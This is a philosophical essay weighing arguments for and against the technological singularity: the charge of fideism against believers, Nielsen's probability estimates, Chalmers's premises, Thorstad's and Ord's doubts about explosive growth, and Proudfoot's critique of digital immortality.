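The framework still allows for induction, the reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones that science mostly relies on. An inductive argument becomes deductive if one adds a suitable premise, for example that a trend which has lasted fifty years will last another thirty. The new premise is uncertain, but a weak rationalist may accept it if it is probable. Bringsjord and colleagues describe weak rationalism as the believer's last possible way to avoid fideism, although they say they have not seen such humility among people who proclaim the coming of superintelligent machines.

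The framework is too lenient because it uses probability only to decide whether each premise is acceptable. Suppose that each of Chalmers's three premises has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. All of them are probable, so a weak rationalist may believe the conclusion. Yet the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The weakest-link rule is correct as an upper limit, since a chain of steps can never be more probable than its least probable step, but a long chain can be far less probable than that.

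In other cases the framework is too harsh. Suppose two of the premises are almost certain and the third has a 40 per cent chance of being true. The chance of superintelligence is then about 40 per cent, which any government would want to know about. But we can learn from the framework only that someone who believes the conclusion on this basis is a fideist.

It also judges arguments one at a time, although several weak arguments can together make a strong case, as when independent witnesses agree. Chisholm thought that propositions with a low level of justification could rise to the level of the evident when they support one another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*.

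Chisholm held that a person who considers a proposition can accept it, deny it or withhold judgement. His example was the proposition that the Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now. It is more reasonable to believe this than to deny it, because popes spend most of their time in Rome. But it is more reasonable still to withhold judgement, because so much could change in five years. By that standard, someone who found the singularity merely probable ought not to believe in it yet. That standard is stricter than weak rationalism, and it would support Bringsjord and colleagues against anyone who was sure that the singularity was coming.

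It also reveals a fourth kind of person, who takes the singularity seriously but neither believes nor denies that it will happen. The chapter has no category for this person because it classifies only believers. Chisholm's threefold choice also does not distinguish someone who gives the singularity a 5 per cent chance from someone who gives it 50 per cent, although the two might make very different plans.

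### Nielsen's estimate

An estimate of this kind already existed. In January 2011 the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen published a blog post about how likely a reasonable person could think the singularity. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's story into three events. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. In event B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. In event C, this transforms the world beyond recognition. C requires B, and B requires A, so

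p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B),

where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens, and p(C|B) is the probability of C if B happens.

He asked how high or low a person could set these numbers without being overconfident, and did not claim to know any of them himself. He thought you would need a deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do to give human-level AI only a 1 per cent chance, and nobody had one. Giving it 99 per cent would mean being sure that no unknown obstacle lay ahead and that civilisation would not suffer a major collapse first. He also cited research on overconfidence, including an experiment from 1960 in which people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

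| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| If so, rapid self-improvement far beyond humans | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| If so, a world transformed | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

The 2012 chapter's singularity is closest to Nielsen's event B, the arrival of the machines, regardless of what they then do to the world. Without his last step, the probability is 1 to 81 per cent on the widest ranges and 4 to 64 per cent on the moderate ones.

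Someone who gives each of Nielsen's three steps a 30 per cent chance has no proof, has perceived nothing, and regards every premise as worse than counterbalanced. But this person believes only that there is roughly a 3 per cent chance that the singularity will come, which takes no faith. Bringsjord and colleagues could fairly accuse someone of wishful thinking who believed, on the same grounds, that it would come.

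Nielsen's readers raised good objections in the comments. One reader, who thought the singularity "tosh", worried that the method would give respectable odds to anything we know little about, such as teacups in the sky. Nielsen replied that we know enough to rule out a teapot in orbit around Saturn, because very few spacecraft have gone there and engineers control the weight of spacecraft so tightly that they would notice a teapot. His reply is a good answer about the teapot, but it doesn't address what to do when we really are ignorant.

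Another reader noticed that the result depends on how many steps one counts. If every uncertain step gets a range of 20 to 90 per cent, splitting one step into two lowers its range to between 4 and 81 per cent, although the facts are the same. Nielsen answered that the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to that of the original step. He is right about the mathematics, but the smaller steps then need higher ranges, and we cannot work out how much higher from a general modesty about what we know.

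The numbers are therefore a judgement about what would be overconfident, and a critic could reasonably start lower. A third reader thought a more honest range would be 0.0001 to 99 per cent. A fourth said the fuss came from the singularity being "a religious question" and compared the calculation to counting angels on the head of a pin. Nielsen's figures are a good example of an attitude that the three norms leave out, though they are not strong evidence that the singularity is likely.

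### The same test for asteroids

If the framework is sound, it should give sensible results for other forecasts about distant events. An asteroid that astronomers have tracked poses no problem for the framework, because they have seen it and can calculate its path from their observations and the laws of motion. An impact by an undiscovered asteroid is a better comparison, because it would be weighty, unseen and temporally removed.

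Suppose someone believes that an undiscovered asteroid will devastate a continent within the next hundred years. Craters show that such impacts happen, but also that they are very rare. The premise that one will happen in that period is therefore far below counterbalanced, which makes the believer a fideist under the framework. "Rash" might be a better word, but the belief does deserve criticism. Now suppose someone believes only that such an impact will happen sometime in the next few hundred million years. This follows from the record of past impacts and the premise that they will continue at roughly the same rate. That premise is at least probable, so weak rationalists can accept the belief.

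So the framework allows some long-range forecasts, provided that the weak form of rationalism is available. Under strong rationalism, which Bringsjord and colleagues prefer, both of these beliefs fail equally, because no premise about the future behaviour of asteroids or the sea level in 2100 is as certain as 1 = 1. Failing a standard that no climate scientist or astronomer could meet cannot show that anything is especially wrong with believers in the singularity.

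The asteroid case also partly supports the 2012 argument. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit by counting craters, but there is no record of past superintelligences to count. Believers in the singularity have to argue from how intelligence and technology work, and such arguments are harder to check.

But people who prepare for asteroid impacts search the sky because there is a small chance of a disaster in their own lifetimes. They do not believe that one will happen, so neither asteroid forecast represents their view, and the framework does not apply to them.

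### Is a person with a bad argument a fideist?

In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a thread on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, a commenter made a simpler objection to the 2011 abstract. The commenter wrote that a fideist thinks he or she has no evidence and doesn't need any. Most believers in the singularity, the commenter argued, think they need evidence and have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong."

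This objection points to a gap in the argument. All three norms concern how one *ought* to believe, so a person can accept the rationalist norm and fail to follow it, just as a person can believe in honesty and still lie. If Chalmers's argument failed, it would follow only that people who rely on it have a bad argument.

Bringsjord and colleagues use "fideist" in two ways. They define fideism as a view about what one ought to believe, but they also call people fideists because their best argument has a weak premise. The second sense applies to a great many people. In a footnote, they write that Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that machines would match human conversation by about 2000, seems guilty of "the same fatal sin" as the believers, because he gave neither a rationalist nor an empiricist argument for his prediction. Turing was too optimistic, but it would be strange to say that he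 recommended faith.

The Bringsjords could fairly reply that they are free to define their terms, and that their definition picks out something worth criticising, namely confidence beyond the evidence. But then "believers are fideists" means only that believers have at least one premise that is not probable, and the comparison with religious faith adds nothing. Another commenter on LessWrong concluded that if the Bringsjords think the singularity improbable, they should just give arguments against it.

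The charge would be more serious if believers kept their confidence after recognising that their arguments had failed. Some may have done so, but showing this would require evidence of how particular people responded to criticism. The chapter offers little more than the authors' impressions of the believers they had met and read. They themselves describe Chalmers's discussion of how to prepare for a singularity as "level-headed".

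They write that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the singularity won't come. They have friends who hold religious beliefs without rationalist or empiricist support, and they don't infer that those beliefs are false. So even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that people who expect superintelligence within a century aren't justified in their confidence, and it would leave open whether superintelligence will arrive by then.

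### High stakes and a 1 per cent chance

It is sometimes sensible to act on an unlikely possibility. The chapter mentions this in a footnote but does not pursue it. The authors' example is a person who accepts Pascal's Wager and so may decide to believe in God even if the evidence is evenly balanced, because the loss from not believing could be infinite. They call this fideism "forced" by considerations of decision theory. The example is awkward for them because they elsewhere list Pascal among the orthodox believers who rejected fideism, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the four philosophers most often called fideists.

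By setting the subject aside, they pass over the most common reason for worrying about superintelligence, which Chalmers gave in his reply to the commentators. Two of them had said that it was better to think about other things, such as environmental catastrophe or our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, it is clearly a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. Thousands could still think about the internet and millions about the environment. He admitted that the hundred might achieve nothing, but argued that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of thinking. He had written more briefly in his original article, reprinted in Chalmers (2016), that "even a small chance" of a singularity is reason enough to consider what form it might take.

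This resembles Pascal's Wager, because both multiply a small probability by a very large gain or loss. But Pascal wanted his reader to believe, and advised doubters to start by going to Mass and taking holy water. Chalmers asks for research, which a person can do while thinking that the singularity will probably never happen. The calculations also differ, because an infinite prize justifies the bet at any chance above zero, while with finite stakes the size of the chance and the cost of acting both matter, and a hundred researchers cost little.

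The comparison does suggest a real objection to Chalmers. Critics of Pascal point out that endless possible gods might each offer an infinite reward, so the Wager gives no reason to choose one over another. In the same way, anyone can describe a catastrophe and claim that it has a 1 per cent chance, and there are not enough researchers to assign a hundred to every such claim. Somebody has to show that the singularity deserves its 1 per cent when most imaginable disasters do not. Nielsen's moderate range starts at about that figure, but it depends on his view that anything much lower would be overconfident. Chalmers can point to his argument for an intelligence explosion, which for this purpose only has to make its conclusion a good deal more likely than an arbitrary fantasy, even if the conclusion remains improbable.

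Bringsjord and colleagues try to show that Chalmers's premises are less than probable. To answer someone who would act on a 1 per cent chance, they would have to show that the premises are very improbable. This matters most for the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, which people can accept while thinking superintelligence unlikely.

### Vinge's reply

The volume's editors invited responses and printed one by Vinge after the chapter. Vinge begins by dismissing the authors' preferred standard, pure rationalism, which he writes "is not much use outside of mathematics". He says the ideal in the sciences is to combine reasoning with clever observations and experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. But one can rarely do this for future progress in science and engineering, because nobody can run the experiment in advance.

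He says people can plan by scenarios. They describe several ways the future might go and work out the risks, symptoms and benchmarks of each, then watch for these and adjust their plans. A planner does not have to believe that any one scenario will come true, just as an army can prepare for three possible wars without predicting that all three will happen. This describes how sensible people treat an uncertain future better than anything in the three norms does, and it explains what a person might do with a probability like Nielsen's.

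Vinge also conceded that some of the people involved in this process may be "somewhat fideistic", and wrote, "That's fine." He argued that without some fideism among entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures, but we would also lose or postpone many wonderful inventions. This is probably true of inventors, whose confidence may help them finish what they start. The defence is weaker for people who only predict what others will invent, because their confidence does not help make the prediction come true. An entrepreneur who fails mostly loses investors' money, whereas a mistaken belief about superintelligence could lead a whole society into complacency or panic.

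Scenario planning can also become an excuse. If no observation would ever lead the planner to drop a scenario, calling it a scenario protects it from criticism as effectively as faith would. Vinge avoided this in 1993 by naming a sign that would count against him, a levelling-off of hardware progress in the early 2000s. People could also check his 2012 prediction year by year. He said he expected automation to gradually take over more of what only people had been able to do, barring technological surprises and disasters such as nuclear war.

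## Whether there were arguments and evidence for the singularity after all

The charge of fideism holds only if every argument for the singularity has a premise that is not even probable. Bringsjord and colleagues examined just one argument, Good's reasoning as Chalmers had restated it. In their introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the volume that contains Bringsjord and colleagues' chapter, Eden, Moor and colleagues describe another, the argument from acceleration. It holds that technological progress has been speeding up for a long time and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. Omitting this argument left only a minor gap, because Chalmers himself distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware. He thought that the main obstacle to AI was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Whether the charge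 holds therefore depends mostly on the support he gave for his own premises.

### Chalmers's support for his premises

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise, that human-level AI will exist within centuries. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that affect one another according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour. Because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, such a simulation would count as AI. He thinks biology suggests that the brain is a machine, since every other organ seems to be one.

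The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer can match human thought. Chalmers answered that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system that relies on unusual quantum processes, and engineers might build a machine that relies on them too. A critic could still say that something non-physical changes what the brain does. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, saw little evidence for this form but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

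He also gave rough dates when he answered his commentators. He thought scientists would more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters in the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science.

Chalmers's other argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might have evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone who asks about it will live on one of those planets, however rare they are, so our own existence is poor evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Chalmers thought there were answers, including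 the apparently separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. He still decided to rely mainly on emulation and give evolution a secondary role, which would be an unusual response to a technical objection about sampling from someone who believed on faith.

Chalmers bases the second premise, that machines more intelligent than any human will soon follow, on what he calls extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary programming and machine learning are probably extendible, because somebody nearly always finds a way to improve a program. Having children is not extendible because, as Chalmers observes, having better sex would not produce much more intelligent children.

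Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. His best argument for the first premise therefore relies on the method that helps least with the second. He reasonably expects emulated brains to help in other ways, for example by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers learn how thinking works, but this is a further prediction.

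The third premise is that machines somewhat more intelligent than us will lead to machines far more intelligent than us. It depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first, and a hundredfold is the figure Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the machines will keep improving but will never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting point.

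Chalmers mentions this second series as one way the thesis might fail. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller increases would reach a limit, Chalmers replied that he defined each new generation as exceeding the last by at least a fixed amount, so steps that shrink towards nothing do not qualify. The reply is correct, but the argument then needs evidence that such generations will keep arriving, and Chalmers offered very little.

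He acknowledged the field's poor record, writing that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and quoting the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God." His first premise still had real support and his second had some, but the third was mostly a plausible assumption.

### Could people compute more than computers can?

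Bringsjord and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue against the first premise. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one step at a time, following a fixed list of rules. An ordinary computer can solve only problems that a Turing machine could also solve, and some problems are too hard for either. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

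An infinite-time Turing machine, an idea that the mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis explored in 2000, can tell whether a program ever stops, though nobody knows how to build one. It follows the same sort of rules as an ordinary Turing machine, but after infinitely many steps it can look at the tape and carry on. So it can run a program for infinitely many steps and then report that the program never stopped.

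Bringsjord and colleagues ask us to suppose that people process information in a way ordinary Turing machines cannot, that AI systems are only ordinary Turing machines, and that the process of creating them is also an ordinary computation. These suppositions are consistent, and if they are all true, AI can never reach the human level. The first premise, that AI will reach that level, is therefore not certain.

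This is right, but it shows very little, since by the chapter's own scale even the cup in front of you is not certain. The same method also shows that it is not certain that human-level AI is impossible, because the supposition that people are ordinary Turing machines is just as consistent.

The chapter then claims that none of the three premises is evident or beyond reasonable doubt, because one can reasonably doubt that the human mind stays within Turing's limit. That doubt needs a reason, and for one the chapter refers readers to two of Bringsjord's earlier works. Even if those works justify the doubt, the premises could still be probable, which is all the weak form of rationalism requires.

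When Bringsjord and colleagues finally ask whether the premises are probable, they argue from the history of AI rather than from infinite-time machines. They say that AI began with Aristotle's work on logic more than two thousand years ago, and that machines in 2012, though fast, could not solve problems as well as a mediocre novice. They conclude that human-level AI looks highly unlikely and then write, "We concede that this isn't much of an argument." Two thousand years of failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because computers existed for only about the last seventy.

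A person hears and says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, and a Turing machine can in principle store any finite list of questions and answers and look them up. So even if a brain can do something that no Turing machine can, some Turing machine might still behave exactly as that person does for a whole life. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, but the example shows that ordinary computers might still match people in the behavioural sense that Chalmers's argument uses.

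Michael Anissimov, a futurist whose response appeared after Vinge's in the same volume, saw no basis for claiming that people are more powerful than Turing machines. He appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute anything that an algorithm can. He said that almost all cognitive scientists suppose that intelligence is a collection of fuzzy algorithms, and it follows that a Turing machine could be intelligent. His argument depends on that supposition, and Bringsjord disputes that thinking consists of algorithms. Still, Anissimov is right that the burden of proof lies on Bringsjord, whose view is unusual.

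Anissimov also suggested that critics start from a feeling that humans are special and then look for arguments to support it, as people once did to separate humans from animals. This may be true of some critics, but their reasons for holding the view don't settle whether it is true. The remark that believers in the singularity long for transcendence has the same weakness.

William Rapaport defends AI more cautiously in *Will AI Succeed?*, his draft half of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. No such argument has been generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is not computable. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think that AI will not eventually match human intelligence. This removes an obstacle to the first premise, but the lack of a proof that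 AI cannot succeed does not show that it will.

Bringsjord used the theory of computation again in *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*, a separate 2012 paper commenting on Chalmers's article. As Chalmers reports it, the main argument is that a machine at Turing's level can never create one above that level, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. A secondary argument is that people are above Turing's level and AI is limited to it.

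The best of Chalmers's four replies is that intelligence does not depend on computational level. If people are at Turing's level, so are mice and apes, and so was Einstein. Intelligence varies enormously within that level, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of the range. So a machine could be superintelligent without leaving that level.

Chalmers also pointed out that the theory limits only what a machine can create from its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that exceed Turing's limit, an ordinary machine with access to them could direct the construction of a device that uses them. He replied to the secondary argument that there is little reason to think people exceed the limit. Bringsjord had elsewhere relied on Gödel's theorem, according to which any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic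 leaves some truths unproved, but Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. And if people do exceed the limit, they presumably do so through some natural process that engineers might one day use too.

The last reply is more speculative than the others because nobody can say what the process is or how to use it. Chalmers needs this reply only if Bringsjord is right about human minds.

### What superintelligence was supposed to mean

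Bringsjord and colleagues had a better complaint. They argued that if believers know that machines more intelligent than people will probably arrive, believers must know what the difference in intelligence consists of. They had searched the believers' writings for "even an atom of an account" of it and found nothing.

They want believers to name functions that the superior machine can compute and people cannot, and they don't accept speed alone as evidence of superior intelligence. Programmers already know how to play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but this would take far too long. They "really wouldn't be that impressed" if aliens landed and announced that their hardware was fast enough to do it. They also wouldn't call a machine ultraintelligent because it could drive every vehicle on the planet at once.

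That demand is too strict. A beginner who keeps losing to a grandmaster can tell that the grandmaster plays better chess without knowing what that skill consists of. Believers do need some test of this kind. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse conveys the size of the gap but provides no way to measure it.

Vinge thought the idea most people find really hard to accept is that a mind equal to a human one could run on a computer at all. He offered Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, as a moderately good existing criterion for this. A machine that passed and was then run much faster would have what Vinge had called "weak superhumanity" in 1993. He called it "weak" because he expected superhuman intelligence to involve a good deal more.

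This is specific enough to answer the complaint, though it doesn't fit Chalmers's argument, which stipulates that greater speed alone is not greater intelligence. It also shows what is wrong with the chess example, where the aliens are unimpressive because their method is stupid and only their hardware is good. A human mind running a thousand times faster would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks, and a laboratory full of such minds would be impressive whatever we called them.

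To avoid the word "intelligence", Chalmers's original article restates the argument in terms of two abilities. The first, perhaps programming, has to amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. The second is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it has to increase along with the first. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, both abilities explode.

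Anyone can then ask whether there is evidence of the link for a particular ability. Chalmers found a benefit to science more plausible than a benefit to happiness. He also warned that abilities that go together in people might not do so in machines. The restated argument is easier to test, but it still needs the proportionality thesis, now applied to programming or whatever the first ability is.

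Another critic supplied the formal account that Bringsjord wanted. Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, some of which are above the human level, and defines superintelligence as any level above ours.

### The toddler and the programming exercise

The critics also appealed to what anyone could observe. In their 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine trying to communicate in natural language, and they counted this as evidence against the singularity. The 2012 chapter repeats the remark and also claims that no machine could turn a standard mathematical description of a function on the natural numbers into a program that computes it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. A typical exercise would be to write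 a program that finds the *n*th prime number, given its definition.

The challenge is unfair if taken literally, because the chapter refers to an "arbitrary" function. Mathematicians can define functions that no program can compute, so human programmers would fail too. The reference to introductory classes suggests that the intended task was easier. Vinge responded to this easier version with "Tell me more!" and thought that computers in 2012 could probably do it about as well as people.

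Neither observation is still true. Language models now hold long conversations with adults on almost any subject and routinely write the kind of programs that beginners learn to write. Toddlers still learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, and they learn about the physical world at the same time. But the chapter's claim was about how well machines could communicate, and language models can explain things that no toddler can, such as a tax form.

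Even in 2012, these failures were weak evidence about the coming century. Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators, had argued that existing systems showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on forecasts that it would arrive within years, or perhaps decades, but did little to undermine a forecast of centuries. Bringsjord and colleagues had allowed a hundred years for the singularity, and both of their examples were out of date within fifteen years.

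If machines' failure to talk like a toddler was evidence against the singularity, their later success must be evidence for it. The critics could respond that a program which talks or writes code is still only a fast processor, as they had said about the machine that drives every car. Vinge had anticipated this response, remarking that people call milestones trivial only after machines have reached them. But the success mainly supports Chalmers's first premise. A machine can talk well and write beginners' programs without being able to design a better machine, which the third premise requires each machine to do again and again.

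### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the case for that repeated improvement. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he argues that believers have not given enough support for the growth they expect afterwards. He does not accuse anyone of faith. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper of the same title and "undersupported" in the published version.

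He begins by showing how much growth believers need. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In Bostrom's model, it first doubles after seven and a half months, then passes a thousand times its starting level before approaching infinity at eighteen months. Growth that approaches infinity at a definite time is called hyperbolic.

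Hyperbolic trends have misled people before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that if the trend continued, the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The other four explain why growth might slow down:

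- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it was fewer than one.
- A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers could speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole would be at most ten times faster.
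- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad supports the last point with a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves. In each, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains. The chess result is less impressive than it looks, because an advantage of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had noted that his argument might succeed on one scale of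 intelligence and fail on another, and the same is true of Thorstad's. But it is still up to believers to say which scale they mean, as Thorstad invites them to do.

Thorstad is most persuasive about the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had offered only one example, saying that the difference between Turing and an average person was relatively small but was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad rightly replies that one case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, cannot show that growth will continue through many generations of machines. He is also right that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

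Bostrom's argument has more parts. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by its recalcitrance, meaning how much effort each improvement takes:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

If the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *I*², so intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

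To support that assumption, Bostrom asked readers to imagine a system whose capacity doubles every eighteen months with roughly constant human effort, and said this would fit the historical record for hardware and software. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, so by that measure recalcitrance was rising. Chips kept improving only because the industry put in more labour and money.

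Semiconductors kept improving for decades after research became harder, because there was more research. If machines did the research, people could copy them, and better machines would get more done. Whether improvement then speeds up or dies away depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. Suppose each doubling of ability doubles the research effort. If it also makes the next doubling four times as hard, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it makes the next doubling only one and a half times as hard, each takes three quarters as long. Thorstad says the difficulty comes from the problem and would face any researcher, human or artificial. He is surely right, but his argument does not tell us how fast the difficulty grows.

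Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than the one Chalmers defended. He considers even a doubling every two years too slow for an intelligence explosion as most believers understand it. But that rate gives a thousandfold increase in twenty years, which is easily fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step. Thorstad's reasons also count against such steady doubling if it has to last long enough, but they count most heavily against Bostrom's eighteen months.

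### How fast could machines improve machines?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on catastrophic risks, reaches a similar result mathematically. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that growth that reaches infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The models neglect the time it takes to get from one generation of machines to the next, which must rapidly approach zero for such growth to be possible.

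In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the singularity, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But designing chips and training models take time, and if no generation could take less than three months, only finitely many doublings would fit. At three months each, the 49 generations in the earlier example, each 10 per cent better than the last, would take about twelve years, which is still quick by Chalmers's standards. Ord also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite in a finite time.

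AI companies now use their models to write software, including software for building later models, so Good's loop is partly real. But even if machines write most of a company's code, that is weak evidence that the loop is speeding up. If programming takes half the time in a research project and machines make it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, so a company whose machines write all its code may have only doubled the speed of its research. Better evidence would be a shorter time between comparable advances, without a matching increase in staff, chips or money.

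*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* partly accepts the philosophers' criticism. It considers the most extreme versions of the explosion highly improbable, but finds it credible that language models and similar systems could quickly improve themselves enough to affect safety. That improvement would be much smaller than Bostrom predicted, and neither falling research productivity nor a minimum generation time rules it out.

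Thorstad's criticism also bears on the danger claim. In Bostrom's account, one project improves so quickly that it gains control of the world before anyone can respond. With slower growth, rivals have time to catch up and the public has time to react, so someone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain how less powerful machines would cause it. Thorstad commends some writers for trying to do this without relying on the singularity, but he thinks their arguments need much more work.

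## Digital immortality as a substitute for the afterlife

Even if machines could improve one another as quickly as Bostrom expected, it would not follow that people could escape death by moving into them. Anyone who hopes to do so also needs a theory of what a person is and what it takes for one to survive. In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot argued that the futurists' theory leads to contradictions. Her chapter appeared in the same 2012 volume in which Bringsjord and colleagues called believers fideists.

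Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, calls their outlook "techno-supernaturalism", a fusion of science and religion in which technology provides what God used to. She mainly criticizes Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that computers of the far future would bring back everyone who had ever lived. She doubts many of Kurzweil's forecasts, but points out that even if he is right about brain scanning and AI, it doesn't follow that people can become immortal.

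### Resurrection by computer

Geraci had already compared Moravec and Kurzweil with Paul. Proudfoot adds the twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides, who called the body "only the carrier of the soul" and expected souls in the world to come to be bodiless, like the angels. For Tipler, the soul is a computer program that happens to run on a brain. He thinks Paul's promise of a "spiritual body" for the dead is "completely accurate", because a simulated body would be a great improvement on the old one and would never die. Isaiah has God destroying death, while Moravec's *Mind Children* has "superintelligent archaeologists armed with wonder-instruments" raising the dead.

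Descriptions of bliss in the afterlife and in the posthuman future are also similar. Maimonides wrote that nobody on earth can comprehend the happiness of the soul in the life to come. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, a future being describes a beauty and joy "that you cannot fathom". Proudfoot objects that if only posthumans can understand posthuman life, the promise has hardly any content. More intelligence might equally bring greater despair or more time to be bored.

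These parallels fit some of her targets better than others. Maimonides also believed that God could return souls to their bodies for another long life on earth, so his view of life after death did not always exclude the body. Moravec did not expect heaven, and warned of "software parasites" that might trouble uploaded minds. Tipler fits best, but he set out to show that physics agrees with religion, so he is poor evidence about futurists who had no such aim.

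### The person as a pattern

Proudfoot attacks patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information that could exist in something other than the present brain. Kurzweil, who uses the term, wrote that he is "principally a pattern that persists in time". Moravec held that the essence of a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and said "the rest is mere jelly". According to patternists, you and a future computer file are the same person if and only if your brain and the file have the same pattern.

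Their main argument is that the matter in our bodies keeps changing. Moravec says that by the middle of our lives, our bodies have probably replaced every atom they had at birth, so only the pattern can make us the same person throughout. Proudfoot replies that a body can remain the same body while its small parts change. If so, the turnover of atoms doesn't settle whether we can survive without our bodies.

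She also complains that patternists don't say which pattern matters. Moravec imagined a machine that copies a person atom by atom. Kurzweil sometimes writes of copying the brain and nervous system, and sometimes of capturing someone's personality, memory and skills, which might require much less. She argues that if patternists can say only that the copy must be detailed enough to be conscious, they have only promised a theory. This is fair criticism of a theory of personal identity, although an engineer could start work on brain scanning without knowing which pattern matters.

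### Two copies of one person

Her central argument uses an old problem, which the philosopher Bernard Williams had put in its classic form. Suppose that a machine records the pattern of A's brain. After A's death, technicians start two files from the recording at the same moment. One file, B, lives on the internet, and the other, C, controls a robot near a distant star. Then:

1. B has A's pattern, so A is B.
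2. C has A's pattern, so A is C.
3. If A is B and A is C, then B is C.
4. But B and C are in different places and have different experiences, so B is not C.

The third step relies on a basic feature of identity. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens and also the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, then Clemens is the author of *Huckleberry Finn*. The patternist cannot say that only B is A, because C has the same claim to being A. If neither is A, then A is dead.

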